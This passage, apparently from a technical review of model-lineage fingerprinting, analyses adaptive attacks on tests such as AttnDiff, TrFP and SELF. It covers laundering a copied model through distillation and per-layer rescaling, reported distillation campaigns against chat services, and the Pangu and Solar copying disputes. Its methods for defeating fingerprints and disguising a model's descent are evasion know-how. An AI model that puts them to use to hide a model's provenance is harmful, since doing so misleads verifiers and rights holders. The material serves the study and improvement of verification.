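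Zhang and colleagues conclude that verifiers should keep a private reserve of probes and replace any that become known. The advice is sensible, but this experiment gives it little support, because the attack mostly failed even on the leaked pairs. With 24 or more leaked pairs, the score never fell below 0.91. An experiment can show that secrecy helps only if the attack works when the probes are known, as the attack on TrFP did.

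The attack probably failed because of its objective. It made the attention shifts smaller, but CKA ignores overall size, so halving every shift would not have changed the score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is not the same as minimising CKA, and they call the experiment a pilot.

Even the one low score, 0.738, hides the copy only if unrelated models score about as high. Tang and colleagues found that they do, but Zhang and colleagues report that unrelated models score below 0.22, and against that baseline 0.738 would not hide the copy.

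### What a secret probe set protects

A test that uses only weights, such as SELF or the centered residual signature, has no key, so the launderer can compute the verifier's score and keep training until it is below the threshold. The verifier still has an advantage because the launderer can't recall released weights, and any test invented later will also apply to them. An attack on one test may also leave evidence for another. For instance, changing the feed-forward matrices to defeat the centered residual signature leaves the inherited Q and K matrices, which AWM can detect. A launderer could add a term to the objective for each known test, and each term would probably reduce capability further, but each of the four evaluations trained a model against a single test.

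If the verifier keeps the test inputs secret, the launderer has to guess how the score will behave on them. Only the particular sample is hidden, though, since the launderer can collect texts of every likely kind. The verifier can make guessing harder by varying the kind of text. Tang and colleagues tried TrFP with five datasets, covering toxicity, privacy, factual accuracy, bias and safety. On each of them, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B scored far closer to its base model than six unrelated models did. The verifier also needs enough texts, because scores fluctuated with 10 to 20 and settled down at 100 to 200.

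If the verifier has to show its secret probes to a court or to the accused developer, later launderers can train against them. The verifier can replace them quickly, since both models only have to process the new texts. AttnDiff's 60 pairs take about five minutes per 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. The queries for a behavioural fingerprint are harder to keep secret, because whoever hosts the suspect model sees every one the verifier sends. Anshul Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that many query-based fingerprints fail against an attacker who targets them.

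Private probes also create a risk for honest developers, because an accuser who can choose the inputs in private can choose the ones that give the desired answer. In the SELF paper, Zhang and colleagues ran REEF on Llama-2-7B and seven unrelated models with different sets of texts. On TruthfulQA the unrelated models scored between 0.19 and 0.24. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, they scored between 0.59 and 0.68, enough to count as related at a cut-off of 0.5. (The choice of inputs may therefore account for some of the disagreement between published REEF scores.)

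Deliberately searching for such inputs does more damage. Zhang and colleagues attacked HuRef with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a population of token sequences and keeps the ones that work best. After 100 generations, the similarity between the feature vectors of Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B had risen from 28% to 95%, though neither model had changed.

A verifier can answer this suspicion by publishing a cryptographic hash of the probes before seeing the suspect model. A hash is a short code that anybody can recompute from the texts but nobody can turn back into them. Once the verifier revealed the probes, the hash would prove that they hadn't been picked to fit the suspect model. A neutral third party could also choose the probes.

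### How much weight the attacks can bear

In all four evaluations, the same people designed the test and the attack. This matters mainly when the attack fails, because a failed attack is only as informative as the effort behind it, and inventors have little reason to spend months breaking their own work. A successful attack is informative whoever runs it, and Thakur and Khoury deserve credit for publishing one against their own method. The weaknesses above don't suggest bad faith. Somebody whose main interest is the test could easily choose an objective that weakens as the attack succeeds, or one that shrinks a quantity that doesn't affect the score.

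The attacks also used little compute. If each of the 1,000 steps against TrFP had processed 100,000 tokens, the attack would have used 100 million, or one twenty-thousandth of Llama 2's pretraining. The other attacks on language models were even shorter. At a compute ratio of 0.01, a launderer could process 200 times as many tokens, enough to alternate between lowering the score and repairing the damage to the model. It is an open question whether the repair would bring back the parent's fingerprint, as retraining might in a partly reinitialised network.

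The claim that a test is robust to adaptive attacks currently means that it survived a short attempt by its inventors. For TrFP, the claim is believable for attackers with a similar budget and similarly narrow probes, because experiments on two real language models showed a clear contrast between known and unknown probes. For SELF and AttnDiff, the failed attacks are too weak to count for much in the tests' favour. The toy result should worry anyone relying on a weights-only test, since the attack raised the loss by only 1.5%. To measure how much a real launderer's model would degrade, someone, preferably with no stake in the test, would need to repeat the experiment on a model with several billion parameters.

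## Distillation into a new architecture

Distillation keeps none of the parent model's weights, unlike the disguises described so far, which keep some of them, even if shuffled, pruned or partly retrained. The launderer creates a new model (the student) with any architecture and random weights, then trains it to imitate the parent (the teacher).

### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a text tells the model only which token came next. A teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is much more information. The usual loss, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2015, uses both:

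$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(y,\text{softmax}(z_s)\big)+\beta\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(z_t/\tau)\,\big\|\,\text{softmax}(z_s/\tau)\big).$$

Here $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the student's and the teacher's logits, and $y$ is the token that came next. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for $y$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is 0 when they match. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two terms.

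The temperature $\tau$ flattens both sets of probabilities. If the teacher's logits for three tokens are 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Dividing the logits by $\tau=2$ first gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the student learns more from how the teacher ranks the unlikely tokens. (The factor $\tau^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients that come with a higher temperature.)

A launderer who has downloaded the parent's weights can compute all of its logits. One with only chat access usually gets just text, so the second term drops out and $y$ is the next token of the teacher's own answer.

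The teacher appears in this formula only through $z_t$. If the launderer first shuffles the parent's neurons and relabels its residual stream, the logits don't change. A student trained on the disguised parent would therefore end up with the same weights, apart from rounding, as one trained on the original from the same random start and on the same texts. Since the student's weights can't depend on how the teacher's are arranged, a direct weight fingerprint can't detect the descent. An invariant weight fingerprint doesn't depend on the arrangement either, so this argument doesn't rule out some resemblance between the teacher's and the student's, and checking for it takes an experiment.

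### Students trained from fresh weights

Thakur and Khoury trained one student for each of their eight small GPT-2-style models, with a temperature of 2 and both loss weights at 0.5. The students had the same shape as their teachers and trained for two epochs, while the teachers had trained for three. On the centered residual signature, the three students in the final test had a mean lineage score of 0.002 against their teachers, compared with 0.003 for the 21 pairs of independent models. All of these scores are far below those of the weight descendants.

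By their definition, a test that calls such a student "unrelated" is correct. Designers of other ownership tests also treat distillation as a borderline case or leave it out. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tests image generators, concentrates on models adapted from stolen weights and treats distillation as a boundary case.

However, the students did not imitate their teachers very closely. A student's most likely next token matched its teacher's 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than an independently trained model's did. TinyStories is simple enough that any two models trained on it mostly agree. A student that copied its teacher much more closely would be a harder case, though the argument about arrangement would still apply.

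Distillation can also train the student to reproduce the activations of some of the teacher's layers. Thakur and Khoury's student models learned from outputs only, so their result doesn't cover this method. A student that matched the teacher's residual stream coordinate by coordinate would probably pick up the parent's coordinate system, as new layers between inherited ones might. An activation fingerprint should then score it very high. A launderer would have little reason to do this, and a student of a different width would need an extra matrix to translate between the two sets of coordinates.

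The signature gives no score to a student whose width or depth differs from its teacher's. Its protocol returns "incompatible", which is easy to misread as evidence of independence. A model can also be both a pruned copy and a student. Meta pruned Llama-3.2-1B from Llama-3.1-8B, then trained it to imitate the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. AWM's testbed lists the earlier Llama-3-8B as the parent of Llama-3.2-1B, and their similarity was still about 3.8%, slightly above that of AWM's unrelated pairs.

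### Activations and outputs of the same students

Thakur and Khoury also ran SVCCA and CKA on the models' activations and IPGuard on their outputs. They counted distilled students as unrelated to their teachers, so linking a student to its teacher would count as an error.

| Test | AUROC, regression networks | AUROC, GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Centered residual signature | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | 1.00 | 0.99 |
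| CKA | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| IPGuard | 0.70 | 0.91 |

These averages mix students with independent models, but they still give some idea of which pairs caused the errors. In the GPT-2 set, 3 of the 24 unrelated pairs are a student and its teacher. If a test ranked all three above every descendant and made no other mistake, its AUROC would be 21/24, or 0.875. CKA scored below that, so it must also have ranked some independent models above descendants. SVCCA made only about 5 mistakes in 504 comparisons, so it rarely ranked a student above a descendant. IPGuard scored 0.91, so the students could account for all of its errors, but some may involve independent models.

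There is no clear sign in this experiment that activations or outputs identify the teacher, but the student imitated the teacher so little that there may not have been much to detect.

### How AttnDiff works

Of the activation fingerprints, AttnDiff comes with the strongest claims about distillation. Its comparison doesn't depend on the number of layers or attention heads, so it can also compare a student with a teacher of a different shape.

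The verifier starts with 60 short prompts, ten each on code, mathematics, economics, medicine, everyday questions and safety. Each has a twin in which one word reverses the meaning, for example by saying that parallel lines "always" rather than "never" intersect. The verifier runs both versions through the model and records every head's attention matrix, which holds the share of attention that each token gives to each earlier token. If the two versions differ in length, averaging neighbouring entries reduces both matrices to the smaller size. Subtracting one from the other gives

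$$\Delta A=\tilde A-A,$$

the shift in attention that the changed word caused. The fingerprint keeps the three largest singular values of each $\Delta A$, which measure how strong the shift is along its main directions.

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every prompt pair gives $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ numbers. Stacking the 60 pairs gives a matrix $F$ with 60 rows and 3,072 columns. A student with 16 layers and 16 heads per layer would have only 768 columns, but CKA can still compare the two models because it uses $FF^\top$, which is 60 × 60 for both.

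Subtracting removes the effects that a prompt's wording and length have on the attention maps in any model. In the AttnDiff paper, Zhang and colleagues found that unrelated models scored 0.34 on average with prompts of about 10 words and 0.16 with prompts of about 30 words. Keeping one singular value instead of three raised the average for unrelated models to 0.27.

### Distilled in name

AttnDiff's appendix on distillation covers four students. In each case, Zhang and colleagues compared the student with the model whose weights it started from:

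| Student | Compared with | PCS | REEF | LLMmap | AttnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Open-R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.674 | 0.987 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.987 | 0.751 | 0.764 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Open-R1-Distill | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.796 | 0.997 |
| Llama-2-7B watermark student | Llama-2-7B | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.929 | 1.000 |

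They conclude that the fingerprint largely survives distillation. But the PCS column, which compares weights directly, shows that these students are lightly fine-tuned copies of the models in the second column. Like the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the 14-billion one started from Qwen's weights and is related to R1 only through the text it was trained on. The comparison doesn't include R1, the teacher. The experiment therefore confirms that AttnDiff recognises fine-tuned models, as its results on Code Llama and Llemma had already shown, but doesn't test whether it can recognise a teacher.

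A verifier who knows only that a model is "distilled" can't tell whether a weight test should find an ancestor, because that depends on which weights the student started from.

### FuseLLM and its three teachers

AttnDiff's results on model merging include a better test of whether the method can recognise a teacher. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama-2-7B and was then trained on the combined predictions of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B and MPT-7B. It inherited weights from Llama-2-7B but learned from the other two only through their outputs.

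| Test | Llama-2-7B | OpenLLaMA-7B | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 1.000 | 0.019 | 0.000 |
| ICS (HuRef) | 0.999 | 0.248 | 0.101 |
| Logits | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| REEF | 1.000 | 0.671 | 0.620 |
| LLMmap | 0.951 | 0.574 | 0.241 |
| AttnDiff | 0.996 | 0.795 | 0.785 |

PCS gives about 0 for the two output-only teachers, as it should. Zhang and colleagues describe AttnDiff's scores of 0.795 and 0.785 as substantial similarity to these teachers. If that were right, AttnDiff would detect a teacher even when the student inherited none of its weights, and distillation would be much less useful to a launderer.

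The scores don't support that, because FuseLLM is almost the same model as Llama-2-7B. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two models' centered 60 × 60 matrices. A score of 0.996 puts FuseLLM about 5 degrees from Llama-2-7B, and 0.785 puts it about 38 degrees from MPT-7B. Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B are therefore at most 43 degrees apart, so their CKA is at least 0.73. Neither was distilled from the other, so nearly all of the 0.785 would be there without any distillation.

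However, the same paper elsewhere gives a score of 0.22 for Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B. The two figures can't both be right if they come from the same prompts and formula. If 0.22 comes from a different set-up, the FuseLLM row has no valid baseline. Tang and colleagues report an average AttnDiff score of 0.75 for unrelated models, which suggests that 0.785 is ordinary for an unrelated pair. REEF's scores of 0.62 and 0.67 are also within the range that studies have found for unrelated models. A fair experiment would score both Llama-2-7B and FuseLLM against each teacher with the same prompts and report the difference.

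### Recognising a model by its answers

LLMmap, a behavioural fingerprinting method, sends a model chosen queries (eight by default) and uses a separately trained network to convert the answers into a vector. It compares two models by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Since a student learns to answer like its teacher, this kind of test seems the natural way to detect distillation.

Results on FuseLLM were mixed, with scores of 0.57 for OpenLLaMA and 0.24 for MPT. In the distillation table, the three students of R1 scored 0.67 to 0.80 against their own base models, so learning from R1 changed their answers considerably. Without a comparison to R1, we can't tell whether their answers moved towards R1's or just away from the base models'.

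The test's error rates are high even for ordinary descendants. The precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report for a cut-off of 0.5 imply that LLMmap missed 6 of 36 weight descendants and wrongly linked 12 of 33 unrelated models. At a cut-off of 0.25, it missed one descendant but wrongly linked 19 of the 33 unrelated models. Its AUROC was 0.893. Some labels in that pool are probably wrong, as noted earlier, but too few to explain error rates this high.

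Whoever hosts the suspect model can also rewrite its answers before the verifier sees them. Zhang and colleagues tried this with WizardMath-7B as the rewriter, and compared the result with LLMmap's original fingerprints:

| Model | Unchanged answers | Paraphrased | Rewritten | In another style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 0.954 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Llama-2-7B watermark student | 0.923 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.885 |
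| Llemma | 0.889 | 0.717 | 0.715 | 0.743 |
| WizardMath | 0.700 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 0.633 |

Rewriting lowered the scores by anywhere from almost nothing to 0.17, which isn't enough to hide any of these models at a cut-off of 0.5. But the rewriter was itself a descendant of Llama 2, so its style may have kept the scores up. Rewriting also needs a second model to process every answer, and rewriting mistakes could lower the quality of the service.

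A verifier has more evidence when a service reveals the full list of next-token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues applied the idea behind AttnDiff to these lists, comparing how the probabilities change when one word reverses a prompt's meaning. A related model scored 0.82 and an unrelated one 0.58. The trial covered only one model of each kind, the related model was derived from the parent's weights rather than distilled as a student, and the original code no longer exists.

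### Methods built to detect distillation

More recent methods are designed to detect distillation itself. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) looks for traces of the teacher in how a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens. Since the models under comparison may be closed, the method trains stand-ins for them. It fine-tunes one copy of Moonlight-16B-A3B, an existing model of this kind, on text from the teacher and another on text from the suspected student, for three epochs each. It then compares how the two copies distribute work among their experts, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures the effort needed to turn one distribution into another.

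In a test with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and versions of OLMoE as the students, the method classified every case correctly on all sets of tasks. Distilled students were 11% to 62% closer to R1 than undistilled ones in how their experts specialise, and 11% to 46% closer in how their experts work together. The gap was smallest on programming contest problems, at 11% and 12%.

A perfect score on one teacher and one family of students is promising, but it doesn't establish the error rate in real disputes. A verifier who suspects a finished model usually has no undistilled version to compare it with. The internet also contains a lot of text written by popular chatbots, so a detector could correctly find that a student learned from R1's outputs even though its developer never queried R1.

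The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or any of the training data. It suits a company that has a closed model and suspects that an open model was distilled from it.

The teacher's owner can also plant a signal in advance. A text watermark uses a secret key to favour certain tokens at each position, depending on the tokens before it. The full name of the Llama 2 student in the distillation table indicates one such scheme, which favours a quarter of the vocabulary by adding 2 to those tokens' logits. Where the model has no preference among tokens, this raises the favoured tokens' combined probability from 25% to about 71%.

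A student trained on such text picks up some of the bias. If a suspect used favoured tokens in 300 of 1,000 positions instead of the expected 250, the probability of this happening by chance would be less than one in 5,000, assuming the positions are independent. Simple counting has a weakness, though, because the favoured set depends on the preceding tokens, so the student learns the bias only in contexts that recur.

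*Watermark Basins* (2026) proposes a detector that avoids this problem. It takes text from the suspect and watermarked text from the teacher, and calculates how training on each would change the weights of a fixed third model that has no watermark. It removes the part of each change that comes from the shared task, then measures how well the remainders align. The null distribution comes from decoy keys that were not used in the watermark. A verifier can generate as many decoys as needed, whereas independently trained models are scarce.

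A student's owner can weaken this detector by continuing to train the student on clean text, which changes how it writes. According to the paper, the watermark remains in the student's weights, and a verifier who has them can still identify it easily. The method doesn't help if the teacher's text wasn't watermarked. If the parent is an open-weight model, the launderer generates the text and can leave the watermark out, unless the developer trained it into the parent's weights.

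### The compute that distillation takes

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, against six for training. If the student has $N_s$ parameters and the teacher $N_t$, and the launderer runs the teacher over all the student's training text, the compute ratio is

$$\frac{(6N_s+2N_t)\,D_{\text{distilled}}}{6N_s\,D_{\text{alone}}},$$

where $D_{\text{distilled}}$ and $D_{\text{alone}}$ are the numbers of tokens the student needs to reach the same quality with and without a teacher.

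When the teacher and student are the same size, distillation takes a third more compute per token than ordinary training. Thakur and Khoury's GPT-2 students used two thirds of their teachers' tokens, so distilling them took about 0.89 times the compute of ordinary training, assuming equal quality. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, each token takes 4.3 times as much compute as in ordinary training, so distillation saves compute only if the student needs less than 23% of the tokens.

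How many tokens a teacher saves depends on the student's training budget. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that distillation can't reach a lower cross-entropy than ordinary training when both have enough data or compute. Distillation is more efficient only if the student's compute or token budget is below a threshold set by the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A launderer always meets the second condition, because someone else has already trained the teacher.

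The main limit on a launderer is the training threshold past which the teacher no longer gives an advantage. A launderer who stops before it gets a better student than ordinary training would produce with the same compute. One who wants the best model of that size has to train past it, where running the teacher only adds compute. The law also implies that a 7-billion-parameter student can't do better than a well-trained ordinary model of its size, at least at next-token prediction, so most of the gap to a 70-billion-parameter parent would remain. Keeping the parent's capability would take a student of about the parent's size.

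### Distillation through a chat service

The other way to distil is to buy or take answers from somebody else's service. Several companies reported in 2026 that this was happening on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) gives the numbers for each company. Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* reports that Google, also in February, complained of actors who had queried its Gemini model up to 100,000 times to copy it.

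Later figures are larger. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports Anthropic's June accusation that operators linked to Alibaba extracted 28 million responses. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026), a news summary, gives a second-hand September figure of 151 million exchanges for a single Alibaba operation. That figure may include some or all of the 28 million.

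The last two columns assume 2,000 tokens per exchange and compare the total with Qwen2.5's pretraining data of up to 18 trillion tokens.

| Accused | Exchanges | Tokens, approx. | Share of 18 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 7 billion | 0.04% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.14% |
| Operators linked to Alibaba (June) | 28 million | 56 billion | 0.3% |
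| One Alibaba operation (September) | 151 million | 302 billion | 1.7% |

The exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Even if the counts are correct and the average exchange was several times longer, the totals are far too small to pretrain a large model. They are enough to teach an existing model new skills, and Anthropic says the companies aimed to improve their own models.

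Anthropic writes that distillers can acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. This is plausible for the capabilities, since training on 26 billion tokens takes around 0.001 of the compute needed to pretrain a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B. But the student still needs a base model. A developer who pretrains the base uses nearly as much compute as training a model without distillation, and a weight test will correctly find no ancestor. A developer who takes the base from somebody else saves that compute, but the student's weights then descend from the base, which AWM or a similar test should detect.

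The evidence in these cases came from the teacher's side. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic traced each of the February campaigns to a company through request metadata, matching IP addresses and signs of shared infrastructure, so it did not need to test the suspect models. A service can also limit how much data a distiller collects. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its new methods cut this data by around 90% to 99%.

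A launderer can download an open-weight parent and run it as a teacher on private machines, so the parent's developer has no requests to trace or block.

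## Public accusations of hidden descent

Anthropic had its own request records to show who was querying Claude. Outsiders who suspect that an open-weight model is a disguised copy usually have only the released files. Since 2024, several people have published accusations based on such files, with very different outcomes.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

Llama3-V, a 2024 model that answers questions about images, is the clearest case because its makers admitted its descent from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes it as a repackaged MiniCPM but wrongly attributes MiniCPM to Moonshot AI. ModelBest and Tsinghua University developed MiniCPM.

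Without the admission, a weight test might have left room for argument. The language part of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 itself descends from Meta's Llama 3, so an honest team that also started from Llama 3 would have made a close relative. In AWM's testbed, extending Llama-3-8B to handle images left nearly 100% similarity. A verifier would therefore have to compare what MiniCPM's developers added, such as the image components. An unusual ability that both models share can also help, if it depends on private training data and Llama 3 lacks it. (It can't separate a copy from a student trained on MiniCPM's answers.)

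Adding random noise to the copied weights would be a poor disguise. Noise a tenth as large as the weights lowers their cosine similarity with the parent's weights only to 0.995, and noise half as large as the weights lowers it to 0.89.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper claimed that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It also accused Huawei of fabricating parts of its technical report, which describes training on about 13 trillion tokens.

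To fingerprint a model, they compute the standard deviation of all the numbers in each layer's Q matrix, which measures how widely the numbers spread around their average. Plotting these values against depth gives a curve. They do the same for K, V and O, then shift and stretch each curve so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When two models differ in depth, they fill in the shorter curve by interpolation. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two models' curves, which is 1 if the curves rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

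Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most pairs in a set of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also found that three fine-tuned models had almost the same curves as their parents, and that Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba openly upcycled from Qwen-1.8B, still closely resembled its parent.

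These checks cover only true descendants. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.9, not far below Pangu's 0.927, between Qwen models that, as far as anyone knows, Alibaba trained separately.

The accusers later added more comparisons. GitHub no longer hosted the original page, but a re-upload, sweetsky123's *LLM Fingerprint*, covers three further quantities: the bias vectors that Qwen models up to version 2.5 add to their queries, keys and values, the normalization weights, and the size of the activations on sample texts. Pangu resembled Qwen2.5-14B on all three. The page concedes that one or two overlaps could be coincidence but argues that there are too many here. This argument is weaker than it would be if the overlaps were independent, because a developer who borrowed Qwen's architecture and training settings, without its weights, would probably produce several of them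 at once.

### The same fingerprint on models of known ancestry

Zeng and colleagues ran the standard-deviation fingerprint on AWM's testbed.

| What developers did to the parent | AUC | Descendants found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.000 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.000 | 100% |
| Extension to images or audio | 1.000 | 100% |
| Upcycling | 0.969 | 80% |
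| Continued pretraining | 0.896 | 30% |
| Pruning | 0.876 | 40% |
| All 60 descendants | 0.957 | 75% |

The standard-deviation fingerprint has the same overall AUC as HuRef, but HuRef found more descendants at the strict criterion. The fingerprint missed 15, of which seven had undergone long continued pretraining, six were pruned and two were upcycled.

Zeng and colleagues warn that this kind of statistic may produce false positives, and their Z-scores support the warning. Descendants trained by reinforcement learning have an average Z-score of only 1.54. Their weights barely change in training, so their correlation with the parent must be close to 1. Even a near-perfect match is therefore only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. If unrelated pairs average 0.5, the middle of the range that Yoon and colleagues report, their scores have a standard deviation of about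 0.32, and Pangu's 0.927 would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the average. With AWM, a near-perfect match is 355 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair.

The reported amount of training also weakens the accusation. The fingerprint detected only three of ten models after 0.5 to 5.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, so 0.927 would be a surprisingly high score even if Huawei had started from Qwen2.5-14B and trained it on 13 trillion more. Yoon and colleagues conclude that their fingerprint survives such training, but this is circular, because their only evidence is the descent they are trying to prove. Huawei may have trained the model much less than it reported, as they suspect, or the curves may match for some other reason.

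### Why the curves can match without copying

The fingerprint reduces the nearly 17 million entries of a Q matrix in Llama-2-7B to one number, their standard deviation. The whole model becomes 128 numbers, four for each of its 32 layers. Two matrices can have the same standard deviation even if none of their entries are similar.

The correlation then compares only the shapes of the curves. Suppose the standard deviations of Q in a four-layer model are 0.010, 0.012, 0.014 and 0.018, and those in an unrelated model are 0.020, 0.021, 0.024 and 0.026. The correlation is 0.97 only because both sequences rise. Real models have more layers, but neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent pieces of evidence. Teams that use similar starting values, learning rates and weight decay may well produce models with similar trends across layers.

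Rescaling can also destroy a true match without changing the model's outputs. Shuffling doesn't affect the fingerprint because it keeps all the entries, and a rotation hardly changes the standard deviation of a large matrix. Yoon and colleagues normalize each curve to cancel rescaling, but this works only if every layer is rescaled by the same factor. A launderer can use a different factor for each layer, multiplying the queries by it and dividing the keys by it. In the four-layer example, factors of 1.80, 1.17, 0.86 and 0.56 reverse the order of the Q values and change the correlation with the parent from 1 to −0.94. The same method works on V and O. Neither a low score nor a high one is therefore enough to settle whether a model descends from the parent.

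### Huawei's reply

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, said on 5 July 2025 that it had not built the Pangu model by further training another manufacturer's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI.

The accusers had also found a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in the Pangu code. Noah's Ark Lab acknowledged that some basic components drew on code from other open-source models. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang Yushuo, 2025) quotes the lab as calling this common practice and saying that it had clearly marked the copyright declarations. Neither report mentions training logs or checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) in the lab's reply. The notice is good evidence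 that Huawei reused code but poor evidence about where the weights came from, since a developer can run Qwen's code on weights that started from random numbers.

People claiming to be on Huawei's team then sent messages confirming the accusation, according to the re-uploaded page, which adds that nobody could check their identities. Digitimes' *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reports that anonymous internal posts later alleged continued training on competitors' models. Digitimes published the article when Wang Yunhe, the head of Noah's Ark Lab, left in 2026 to found a startup, but his departure doesn't bear on the model's origin.

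The question remains open, but somebody could probably narrow it down because both models' weights are public. Zeng and colleagues cite the dispute as a reason for developing better tests, but Pangu isn't among their 60 descendants. Extrapolating from the two long-trained Qwen2.5 models, as before, gives an AWM similarity of roughly 18% to 24% after 13 trillion tokens, far above that of any unrelated pair. Pangu's vocabulary differs from Qwen's, and Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei randomly initialised the embeddings of tokens that didn't match, but this would not stop the test if enough inherited rows remained. A score near zero would be strong evidence against the accusation, though it could not rule out laundering that attacked AWM's alignment step.

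### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

The next prominent accusation rested on an even smaller part of the model. On 30 December 2025 the South Korean company Upstage released Solar Open 100B, built for a government programme to develop independent Korean models. Around New Year Ko Seok-hyun, the chief executive of another AI company, Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The accusation was serious because public money was involved.

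Ko based his accusation on the normalization weights, the learned scales in the normalization steps. According to *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), in the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo (동아일보), he reported a cosine similarity of 0.989 between corresponding layers and argued that independent models should score about 0.38. He claimed that Upstage had retrained the embeddings, the attention matrices and the experts.

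The trouble is that normalization weights usually start at 1 and stay near it. If two models' weights both average $m$ and vary around it independently with standard deviation $s$, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}.$$

Two independent vectors whose entries have mean $m=1$ and standard deviation $s=0.1$ have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so a high value isn't evidence of copying. For example, $(1.1,\,0.9,\,1.0,\,1.0)$ and $(1.0,\,1.0,\,1.1,\,0.9)$ have a cosine of 0.995, although they deviate from 1 in different entries. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean first and gives exactly 0. Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, recommended Pearson correlation during the dispute over Solar and GLM, and Dong-A Ilbo reports that it was near zero for the two models.

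Ko's method also linked models that nobody suspects of being related. Upstage pointed to similarities of 99% with Llama-3-8B and with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. An anonymous counter-analysis, which Park (박) describes in *“국가대표 AI 업스테이지 중국 표절” 주장…업스테이지 대표 “전 과정 공개” 반박*, found Phi and GLM more than 90% similar by the same calculation. These comparisons form a rough null distribution, and Ko's 0.989 falls within it. His baseline of 0.38 came from comparing different layers, so it shows only that layers at the same depth are more alike than layers at different depths.

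Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, suggests better evidence in Shim's (심) *업스테이지 ‘중국 AI 모델 복사’ 주장에 “검증하겠다”*. He recommends comparing the variance of the weights and their absolute differences, and checking whether outliers occur in the same positions. The last check is a good one because coordinates have no natural order, so two models that started from different random weights would have an unusually large scale at the same position only by chance. A copy would inherit the position, unless a launderer had permuted the residual stream.

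Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, also noted that the normalization weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model. This was a weaker answer, because a small part can still identify a parent if the match is specific enough. AWM, for example, aligns two models using about 2% of their weights. Kim had a better answer about the vocabulary. Critics had suggested that Upstage took GLM's roughly 151,000 tokens and added 45,000. In that case about 77% of Solar's tokens would also be in GLM's vocabulary, but Kim put the overlap at 80,000, around 41%. This is evidence that Upstage built its own vocabulary, though a launderer can replace a vocabulary and still keep the parent's weights.

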